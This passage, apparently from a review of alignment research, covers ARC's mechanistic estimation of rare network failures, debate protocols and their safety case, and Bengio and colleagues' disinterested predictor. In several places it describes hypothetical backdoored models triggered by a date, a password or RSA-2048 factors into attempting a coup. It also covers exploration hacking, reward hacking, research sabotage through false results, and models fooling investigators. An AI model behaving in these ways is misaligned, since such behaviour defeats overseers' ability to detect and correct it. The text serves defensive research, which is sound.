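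E_c[(G(θ, π, c, N) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))] / N

θ stands for the weights, and the advice may be no longer than a fixed multiple of their length. The input has two random parts, a context c and a remainder x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a given c. If there were no context, the advice could state the answer. With a context, the advice has to describe the network, because there are far too many contexts to list an answer for each.

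The estimate must also be mechanistic, which means deduced from the network's structure. ARC's 2026 overview of its research, written from one researcher's point of view, describes the term as having no clear definition but gives the rule that you should never assume behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. In one example, each whole number up to 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 100 of these numbers, and 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimated average score of 20/100, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are unrelated, which gives an average of zero. It then corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002.

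The rule is meant for networks that behave well on the inputs people try. Good behaviour on 100 inputs does not lower a mechanistic estimate of misbehaviour on other inputs, unless something in the weights would make the good behaviour continue.

ARC argues that such a cautious method could keep up with sampling. Its reasoning is that if a network differs from a simple estimate by more than chance would explain, some structure is responsible, and that structure can be described in the advice. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. No advice can explain why the figure is 49% rather than 50%, but advice can identify the other 90 bits as irrelevant. The estimator then tries all 1,024 combinations and gets the exact answer, while sampling needs about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%.

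The gain can be far larger for rare events. Suppose the detector C fires only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds once in a million cases. If the structure of the network shows that they are independent, the chance of all three is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Suppose a network fails only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the failure by sampling all three together would take about 10^18 runs. Measuring the conditions separately would take roughly a million runs each, or three million in total. That is the bare minimum, since a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million runs.

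The smaller number of runs is enough only if the three conditions are independent. If some rare cause makes all three hold together in one case out of a billion, the true probability is a billion times the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal it. An explanation that overlooks one connection inside the network could therefore make the estimated probability of a serious failure negligible when the true probability is not.

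### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC tried estimating low probabilities on real language models before it adopted the matching sampling principle. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure might have a negligible probability during testing and become common later. Hilton's team tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular rare word on random inputs. The models were transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with only one to four layers.

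One group of methods, importance sampling, looks for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for having looked. Suppose a failure can occur only when the input contains a word that appears once in a million inputs, and then occurs half the time. A tester who puts the word into half of 1,000 inputs will see about 250 failures. These inputs are 500,000 times too common in the test, so each failure counts for only 1/500,000, and the estimate is

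250/1,000 × 1/500,000 = 5 × 10^−7

This is the correct probability.

The other group, activation extrapolation, is closer to ARC's idea. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and in these experiments it always chose the word with the highest score. Suppose the rare word's score is on average 5 points below the highest score among the other words, with a standard deviation of 1. If this gap follows a bell curve, the model chooses the rare word about 3 times in 10 million. A few thousand runs are enough to measure the average and the spread, even if the model never chooses the rare word. The method's weakness is that it assumes a bell curve, which may fit the ordinary cases well and the extreme ones badly.

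Both groups of methods beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) calls this a negative result for ARC's own methods. The experiments did not test one limit of searching for bad inputs. If a model misbehaves only when given a password, and its weights contain only a scrambled version of that password, no feasible search will find the password. A calculation could still estimate how often an input would match by treating the scrambled version as random.

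Matolcsi doubts that the approach can scale to realistic questions. One example is how likely a chatbot, given ten random dictionary words, is to write at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. Matolcsi considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because a story can reach that ending in so many ways.

### Random networks

ARC has since gone back to a simpler case, untrained networks with random weights. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. ARC wants to know the network's average output when the inputs are random numbers from a standard bell curve.

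Its method, cumulant propagation, calculates summary statistics called cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. Higher ones describe lopsidedness, heavy tails and dependence among several neurons.

A tiny network shows where the errors arise. If z follows the standard bell curve, max(z, 0) has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Now let a second-layer neuron compute max(a − b, 0) from two independent outputs of this kind. The difference a − b has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.682. Treating it as a bell curve gives

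√0.682 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329

The correct average is 0.282. The curve fits badly because a and b are both zero a quarter of the time. Using higher cumulants would reduce the error. The error also shrinks in wider networks, because the sum of hundreds of small random contributions is close to a bell curve.

In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that the method is more accurate than sampling for wide networks, both in theory and in practice, and does not require running the network. Deep networks are harder because errors carry over from each layer to the next.

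That summer ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem to the public as the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) specifies networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a limit of 272 billion arithmetic operations per network. Running such a network once takes about 4.2 million operations, so the limit allows about 65,000 runs. The organisers used about 15,000 times as many operations as the limit to compute the reference answers.

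According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. ARC had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete better.

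*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries written with help from a language model, shows that the method quickly gets worse as networks get deeper. Tracking only means and variances gave a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. For ARC's version with third-order cumulants, one team measured a 46-fold gain at four layers but only a 1.3-fold gain at 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. The published entry with the lowest error combined calculation with sampling. It used the weights to identify neurons that are almost always on or off, calculated what it could about those, and used its samples for the uncertain ones. The top-ranked teams published nothing, so better methods may exist.

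These results do not refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithms, not the best that contestants found in six weeks. But they count against cumulant propagation in its present form, because the networks that matter for safety are deep as well as wide. A good result on the Phase 2 networks would be weaker evidence than one on the original design, since the organisers chose the new shape to suit the method.

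### From random to trained networks

A random network cannot have learned to deceive, because it has not been trained. ARC hopes to start from a good estimate for the random network and update that estimate at every step of training.

In a random network, an estimator can usually ignore high-order cumulants because they are small. Training introduces structure that can make them large, which causes simple estimates to fail. In 2025 ARC was studying two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer was trained. It reported substantial progress but no full solution.

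ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of fully trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform small tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining all of AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. A model with a trillion weights is about 700 million times as large as the biggest AlgZoo network.

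ARC wants to collect the advice during training instead of extracting it from the finished network. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them afterwards would not uncover their structure, but someone who had watched the structure form could still describe it. ARC hopes that a second program could write the advice while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself. Doubling the compute would be well worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe.

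The form of the advice is undecided, but one idea is a list of short programs that could each have produced the network. For example, AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, has a great many weights, but a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce them. ARC concedes in its overview that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

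### Training against an estimated catastrophe

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, and Hilton remained vice president of research. ARC now plans to record structure as training creates it, turn the record into advice, and use the advice to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the network to lower that estimate. Because the estimate is based on the network's workings, this training could in principle penalise behaviour that has not happened yet, whereas ordinary training penalises only what the network does on the training inputs.

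Christiano describes this as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which seems very likely to Christiano. The second, which Christiano considers less likely than not, is that finding the explanation of a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself through training. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The case for trying is that existing methods of alignment and control have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and other research would then mostly have gained time. Christiano also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

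Goodhart's law applies to this estimate too, because training may lower it only by causing the estimator to underestimate the risk. Matolcsi lists this as one reason for doubt. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when networks are trained to lower its estimates, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on random networks.

### Which facts need an explanation

Matolcsi's main objection concerns facts that a network has picked up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model's behavior has to include such facts as assumptions. But an explanation that also assumes "the model behaves well when asked to" is useless for safety, and Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

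The search for explanations could also spend its compute on theories the model never learned. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might connect them by deriving Newton's theory of gravity, and run out of compute before it reaches anything to do with deception.

ARC changed its position in response to these problems. In 2025 it was willing to accept some facts about computation as given, for example that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. By 2026 it held that everything inside a purely computational system needs an explanation. An estimator given the rules of chess and both players' networks should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a program's chance of winning. The explanation leaves out details that have no structure, and the estimator handles them by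 computing for longer, as with the 1,024 combinations above.

The method may use samples only to learn facts about the outside world. ARC's overview justifies this exception on the grounds that training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised nature to do so. Among possible facts about the data, the method would favour simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack" over "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

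This gives a clearer rule than before but a harder task, since ARC must now explain everything a network computes. It also makes failure easier to recognise, because if ARC cannot explain a small network doing arithmetic, it can no longer say that the unexplained part was a fact about the world.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The calculation also needs a definition of catastrophe precise enough for a program to apply. While Matolcsi was there, ARC often assumed a detector that was reliable but too slow for everyday use, such as a weaker, trusted model that spends a very long time analyzing each action of a stronger one. It is unclear whether the weaker model would stay trustworthy while reasoning for that long, or whether it could understand everything the stronger model does.

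According to ARC's overview, the most neglected part of the programme is choosing what to align a system to. Christiano's provisional answer is to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. This probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator has no concept of "trying". A model that could fool the investigators would go undetected. Fooling them would be harder if the estimate assumed that they first shut down every AI system and chose the most revealing moment to look, but Christiano says even this is far from foolproof.

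The choice of input distribution is also a problem, because a model may fail only on inputs that developers cannot produce. In an example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, and then attempts a coup. A random guess has roughly a 1 in 10^308 chance of being one of the factors. Matolcsi points out that any distribution developers can sample from will therefore give the coup too small a probability for training to respond to. ARC wants its descriptions of distributions to include inputs that nobody can yet produce. "The correct factors of RSA-2048" describes a definite input even if nobody can compute it, and an estimator might be able to reason about what the model would do on receiving it. ARC has not published a method for this.

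### The guarantee that success would give

A proof of the matching sampling principle would not be enough to bound rare failures. Suppose catastrophes have a probability of one in a billion, and the estimator may use as much computing time as 10,000 runs. The principle then allows a squared error of

10^−9 / 10^4 = 10^−13

and so a typical error of about 3 × 10^−7, which is 300 times the probability in question. An estimator that always answered "zero" would meet this standard. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained ones, because they have so much structure to exploit. The guarantee would depend on that expectation, which goes beyond what the principle promises.

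If it held, developers would have a probabilistic, average-case guarantee that, over a stated distribution of inputs, the detector fires with about a stated probability. This would be an estimate, not an upper limit. In the version of the principle that covers training, the estimate is also accurate only on average over the random choices made during training, so it could be badly off for a particular network. The guarantee would cover only the network analyzed, and ARC does not claim that an aligned AI system would succeed in aligning the systems it builds.

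Developers could test the method on failures common enough to count, for example by comparing an estimate of one in a thousand with the results of a million runs. They could not do this for a failure expected once in 10^18 uses, so they would have to trust that the method still works for failures that rare.

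## Guarantees that training rewards honesty

Developers who cannot calculate how often a network will fail may still be able to prove something about the training that produced it. Two lines of research look for proofs that a system will be honest if training reaches the optimum of a well-chosen objective. In the first, two AI systems earn rewards by debating in front of a judge. In the second, one system learns to make predictions and is never rewarded for their effects. Neither kind of proof requires understanding the network's weights, but nobody yet knows how to check that training has reached the optimum.

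### The debate game

People can train an AI system by scoring its answers, as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for questions where people cannot tell the difference. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

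Suppose two systems debate where a judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither system lists all the advantages of both places, because each statement only has to answer the one before it. The systems are also allowed to give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

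The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues think experiments are needed to tell whether this holds in a given setting.

### What a limited judge can settle

In an idealised setting, mathematicians can prove how much debate adds to a judge's abilities. Let the judge be a polynomial-time program H, and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Without debaters, the program can settle only questions q that it can work out itself. If one debater supplies a piece of evidence x, the program can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), such as whether a large puzzle has a solution, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. If an opponent can reply with y, it can settle ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which is true when some x survives every reply. Further rounds extend the formula:

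∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

If the number of rounds can grow polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the question's length, these formulas cover the whole class PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can therefore settle any problem in PSPACE.

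Counting primes shows how this works. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20 (1,048,576). Suppose one debater, the claimant, says there are 82,026. To check this directly, the judge would have to test about a million numbers. In the debate, the claimant must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true figures are 43,390 and 38,635, so if the claimant's figures add up to 82,026, at least one of them is false. The other debater, the challenger, picks a half with a false figure, and the claimant must split that half the same way. After 20 steps the range contains one number, say 1,048,575, and the claimant has to call it prime. The judge sees that it ends in 5 and rules against the claimant, having checked only 20 additions and one number. A claimant who gave the right total could have given true figures at every step and won.

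*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that whenever debate can decide a problem, it can do so with a judge who looks up only O(log n) items in the transcript, where n is the length of the question. Doubling the length adds only a fixed number of items.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program given only six pixels of each image, identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge identified 88.9% correctly.

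### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The challenger in the prime example has to know the true counts. A challenger who knew only that the total was wrong would have to guess which half to attack at each step, with about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the single false claim. Researchers call an argument obfuscated if it contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both debaters know the claim is false. The claimant says that a number x is prime, but x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The claimant divides the numbers below x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. The challenger cannot tell which interval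 to dispute, so the claimant usually wins. In experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, obfuscated arguments also arose without anyone planning them.

A protocol from 2024 avoids the problem by making the claimant write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to produce or read the whole argument.

In prover-estimator debate, the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability p of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether p is too low or too high. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the subclaim is true, and the prover's reward is

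s × (truth − p)

where "truth" is 1 or 0, and s is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". In earlier rounds, the rules compare the estimator's new probabilities with its previous ones instead.

Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", its average reward is

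9/10 × 0.1 − 1/10 × 0.9 = 0

so it gains nothing from the obfuscation. If all ten subclaims were true and the prover knew it, it could say "too low" every time and gain 0.1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average gain from false arguments small without needing vastly more computing power. Their bound on the extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its construction uses the true answers, and training would have to find the estimator without them.

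### Stable arguments

An honest prover can still lose if its argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof with 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

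The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but does not cause it to reward false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the present authors found the error, and a July 2026 revision corrects it by limiting how much the probability of each subclaim may change separately.

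Even the corrected theorem helps only with some kinds of argument. It guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds, and training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. In the prime example, the total is right only if the figures for both halves are right, so ρ is 2. Over 20 rounds, ρ^d is about a million, which is roughly the number of primality tests that debate was meant to avoid. The protocol saves more work when many subclaims support a conclusion independently, but then the bound on the estimator's computation grows quickly.

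### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at Britain's AISI, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show before relying on such a theorem. The sketch is about an imaginary AI system somewhat better than people at AI research. The system works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The sketch treats the system as honest if its answers are correct, and makes four main claims.

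| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that efficient players exist; signs that further training adds little | The system may avoid good strategies so that training does not reinforce them |
| At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases | A proof about the protocol; trials of human judges | Judges may make systematic errors |
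| The error rate stays below a set limit during use | Debate and retraining continue throughout deployment | A few errors between updates must do little harm |
| At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | The sealed datacentre; estimates of how many bad actions sabotage requires | Harm may build up slowly or across separate runs |

Buhl and colleagues call this type of argument an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. The theorem does not show how close a particular training run has come to the equilibrium.

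The second claim is that debate gives the same answers as an ideal process, with far less work. The ideal process would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have people judge every branch, which would take too much work in practice. It might also give wrong answers even if every individual judgement is right. For example, a debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice.

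The fourth claim also needs more than a low error rate. The developer would have to show that errors do not cluster in a few runs. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions, each run has 1,000 actions, and 1% of all actions are bad. Runs then average ten bad actions, but one run in ten could have 100, enough for sabotage, while the others have none.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also expect the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in settings where a few errors do little harm. They hope the approach can support using earlier systems for alignment research.

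### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to avoid training an agent in the first place. They argue that AI systems acquire unintended goals because developers train them to imitate people and then reward them for pleasing evaluators. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI Predictor, estimates how likely a statement y is to be true in a context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

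P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the probability before seeing any data and D_n is a dataset of n records. Such a predictor is honest in the sense that its answers depend on the evidence and do not serve any aim. It can still be wrong.

The accuracy argument starts with how the records describe what people say. Suppose 90% of used cars have never been in an accident. Their sellers always say so, and 80% of the other cars' sellers say the same. A system that imitates sellers will say "no accidents" 98% of the time. When a seller says it, the probability that it is true is 90/98, or about 92%. Bengio and colleagues would therefore record "the seller said that the car had no accidents" as the fact, and leave the car's history as an unknown for the Predictor to estimate. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts in their own right.

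A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that could account for the records. When someone makes a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. One fact can explain what many people said in different places, so Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour a model of the world over a model of how people talk. With enough data and computation, the Predictor's estimates should approach the posterior, and cases where it is confident but the posterior is uncertain should become vanishingly rare.

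This conclusion is asymptotic, and it assumes realizability, meaning that a correct model of the world must be among the Predictor's candidate models. Kosoy's research programme tries to weaken this assumption. The conclusion also assumes that factual statements keep their intended meaning in subjects where the data consist almost entirely of people's claims, which Bengio and colleagues say needs testing. They specify what converting raw text into records must achieve, but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

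### Training that ignores consequences

A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making depositors withdraw their money. If developers rewarded forecasts for coming true after release, they would be rewarding the system for causing bank failures. The safety argument therefore requires consequence-invariance, which means that training must not favour a predictor because of the effects of its deployed answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. Developers could not choose between two versions by comparing how well their forecasts turned out in use, but they could add the outcomes to the dataset for a later predictor.

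The formal definition uses symmetries. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses. If Q is a predictor, σQ is its mirror image under this swap. Training is consequence-invariant if

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

where ν is the probability that a training step changes one predictor into another. Training then cannot prefer a predictor that brings about heads to one that brings about tails.

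Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the same symmetry means for a finished predictor with a counter that moves left or right along a number line, where the predictor's forecasts influence the direction. A consequence-invariant predictor that pulled the counter towards +5 from one side would have to pull it equally towards −5 from the other, so it could not steer the counter to +5 from every starting point. But it could steer the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many symmetries would move a real harm somewhere else, which the paper does not analyse.

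### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Before releasing an answer, the proposed system would use the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would raise those odds beyond a set limit despite this check. To do that, it would usually have to underestimate the harm on many occasions. The main theorem is

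Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by their distance from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. The proof is only a few lines long, so the argument depends on showing that R and C are small.

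The argument for a small R is geometric. Suppose a predictor's errors form an arrow in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and a harmful plan requires at least half of the arrow's squared length to lie in ten particular dimensions. If the arrow points in a random direction, those ten dimensions contain 1% of its squared length on average, and the chance that they contain half or more is below 1 in 10^140. This chance falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, which is why Bengio and colleagues call deceptive predictors exponentially sparse.

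Bengio and colleagues also describe a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But a single misconception, for example that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. The danger would then be as likely as the Predictor learning that misconception. They call the 10^−20,000 figure illustrative and say the theorem does not assume independence. They also accept that the geometric argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective hardly penalises.

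Consequence-invariance is meant to keep C small because training does not directly select for harmful combinations of errors, though it could still favour them by accident. Researchers cannot calculate C or R in practice. They could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

Bengio and colleagues say they have not established R for any specific scenario. They measure safety relative to the posterior, so the theorem does not help if the data fail to reveal a hazard. It also does not cover misuse, agents that other people build around the Predictor, or groups of interacting predictors. The paper only partly addresses the possibility that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express as statements.

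The theorem also does not establish that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the check, which is a separate assumption. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.001, too little for the check to withhold the answer. If the effects add up over 10,000 answers, the odds rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The probability of a disaster that began at one in a million would then be about 2%.

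### How close training must come

Debate is guaranteed to give correct answers only if training gets very close to the optimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if each player's reward is within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best it could achieve. For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01. In a debate like the one about primes, with ρ = 2 and d = 20 rounds, each player's reward may fall short by only about five billionths of a point. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the margin is a more realistic 0.00016.

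Training that appears to have stopped improving may still be far from the optimum. In exploration hacking, a system never tries certain strategies during training, so training cannot reinforce them. One possible test is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent. If the prover's reward then drops sharply, its earlier success may have depended on the opponent not trying certain arguments. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas, but say that nobody yet knows how to reliably guarantee against exploration hacking.

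Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem is meant to apply at every step of training, so it does not require the Predictor to reach its optimum. Their paper also gives a simpler result that does not assume C is small, but that result holds only in the limit as the Predictor approaches the posterior.

Experiments have begun to show whether debate at least improves training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model scores another's answers. The trained model may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, a form of reward hacking. With debate, the scorer stayed accurate throughout training, and the trained model's accuracy peaked higher and did not decline afterwards. In an earlier experiment, where the model had largely mastered the questions before training began, debate improved accuracy while reward hacking got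 worse.

### When the judge is wrong

Random mistakes by judges tend to cancel out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic mistakes. Suppose the judge in the prime example believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. The claimant can add one to the true total and attribute the extra prime to 91. The challenger correctly traces the error to 91, but the judge rules for the claimant. The judge would decide every such debate wrongly, even if they were right about all the other numbers.

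Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggested selecting better judges, training them, or using several, though using several helps little if they share the bias.

Recent experiments give conflicting results on how well debate helps judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people start with strong opinions. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that simulated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found instead that debate helped human judges but not weaker AI judges. This matters because human time is expensive, so developers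 would probably use AI judges for most training debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for AI judges, but it also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which success fell as the supervised system became stronger. Debate did best of the four when the difference in strength between the overseer and the supervised system was fixed.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that cognitive biases undermine debate as a safety method. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they believe, which favours the truth only when those beliefs are correct.

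Researchers can measure judges' accuracy only on questions with known answers. Such experiments can reveal biases, but they cannot bound judges' errors on questions that no person can answer, which debate is meant for.

### From honest answers to safe actions

A system can be honest and still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and tell the truth while disclosing information it should have kept private. A research system could choose, among equally good designs, the one that best serves a hidden aim. Every statement in its paper would be true, so a debate about the paper's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Buhl and colleagues propose debating the system's individual actions as well, and list the step from honesty to alignment among their open problems.

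An honest predictor helps its users only with the questions they ask. If they ask whether a new industrial process will be profitable, it may correctly answer "97%" without mentioning that the process will poison a river. The safety check in Bengio and colleagues' design automatically queries the Predictor about harm, but its designers have to specify which harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a specification able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem alone. They do not think their design needs a perfect specification, because the Predictor is never trained to achieve or avoid the specified harm. An agent that used the Predictor to search for plans would reintroduce that pressure on the specification.

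## Laws of how networks learn

The proofs about debate and honest prediction describe what training would produce under ideal conditions. Predicting what it produces in practice requires a theory of deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, and nobody has a complete one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is emerging and calls it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. In this analogy, the network's list of weights is the object that moves during training, and the gradient is the force. The gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors.

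Researchers can record every weight at every step of training, but the process is still hard to understand because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the data. Simon and colleagues present five kinds of evidence that training nonetheless follows simple laws.

### Networks simple enough to solve

Some simplified networks have exact solutions. A deep linear network only multiplies and adds, without the nonlinear steps that let ordinary networks represent complicated functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such networks learn. In the smallest case, the network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and has to learn to multiply by s. If a and b start out equal, their product u changes according to

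τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ sets the unit of time. While u is tiny it also grows slowly, because its growth is proportional to its size. If u starts at one millionth and s is 1, u is still below 0.1 after 5.8 units of time, but above 0.9 after 8.1. The loss hardly changes for a long time and then drops abruptly.

With suitable data and starting weights, a larger linear network learns each pattern in its data along a separate curve of this kind, starting with the strongest patterns. A pattern of strength 4 reaches half its final value after 1.9 units of time, compared with 6.9 for a pattern of strength 1. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network trained on the same task, but warned that the resemblance probably depends on the problem.

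Theorists derive other laws by imagining a layer with infinitely many neurons. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 neurons' contributions, divided by 100, the square root of 10,000. To raise the output by 1, each contribution has to change by only 0.01. The wider the layer, the smaller this change, so an infinitely wide network can fit its data while its neurons barely change from their random starting values. If developers divide the sum by 10,000 instead, each contribution has to change by 1, and the neurons adapt to the data. Theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich.

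The distinction also holds for networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated a 2019 experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they scaled the output down, the 200 neurons turned towards the directions of the three. When they scaled it up, the neurons hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a falling loss what has happened inside a network.

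### Scaling laws

Developers rely most on scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as models, datasets or computing budgets grow. For a model with N weights, the usual form is

L(N) = L∞ + A · N^(−α)

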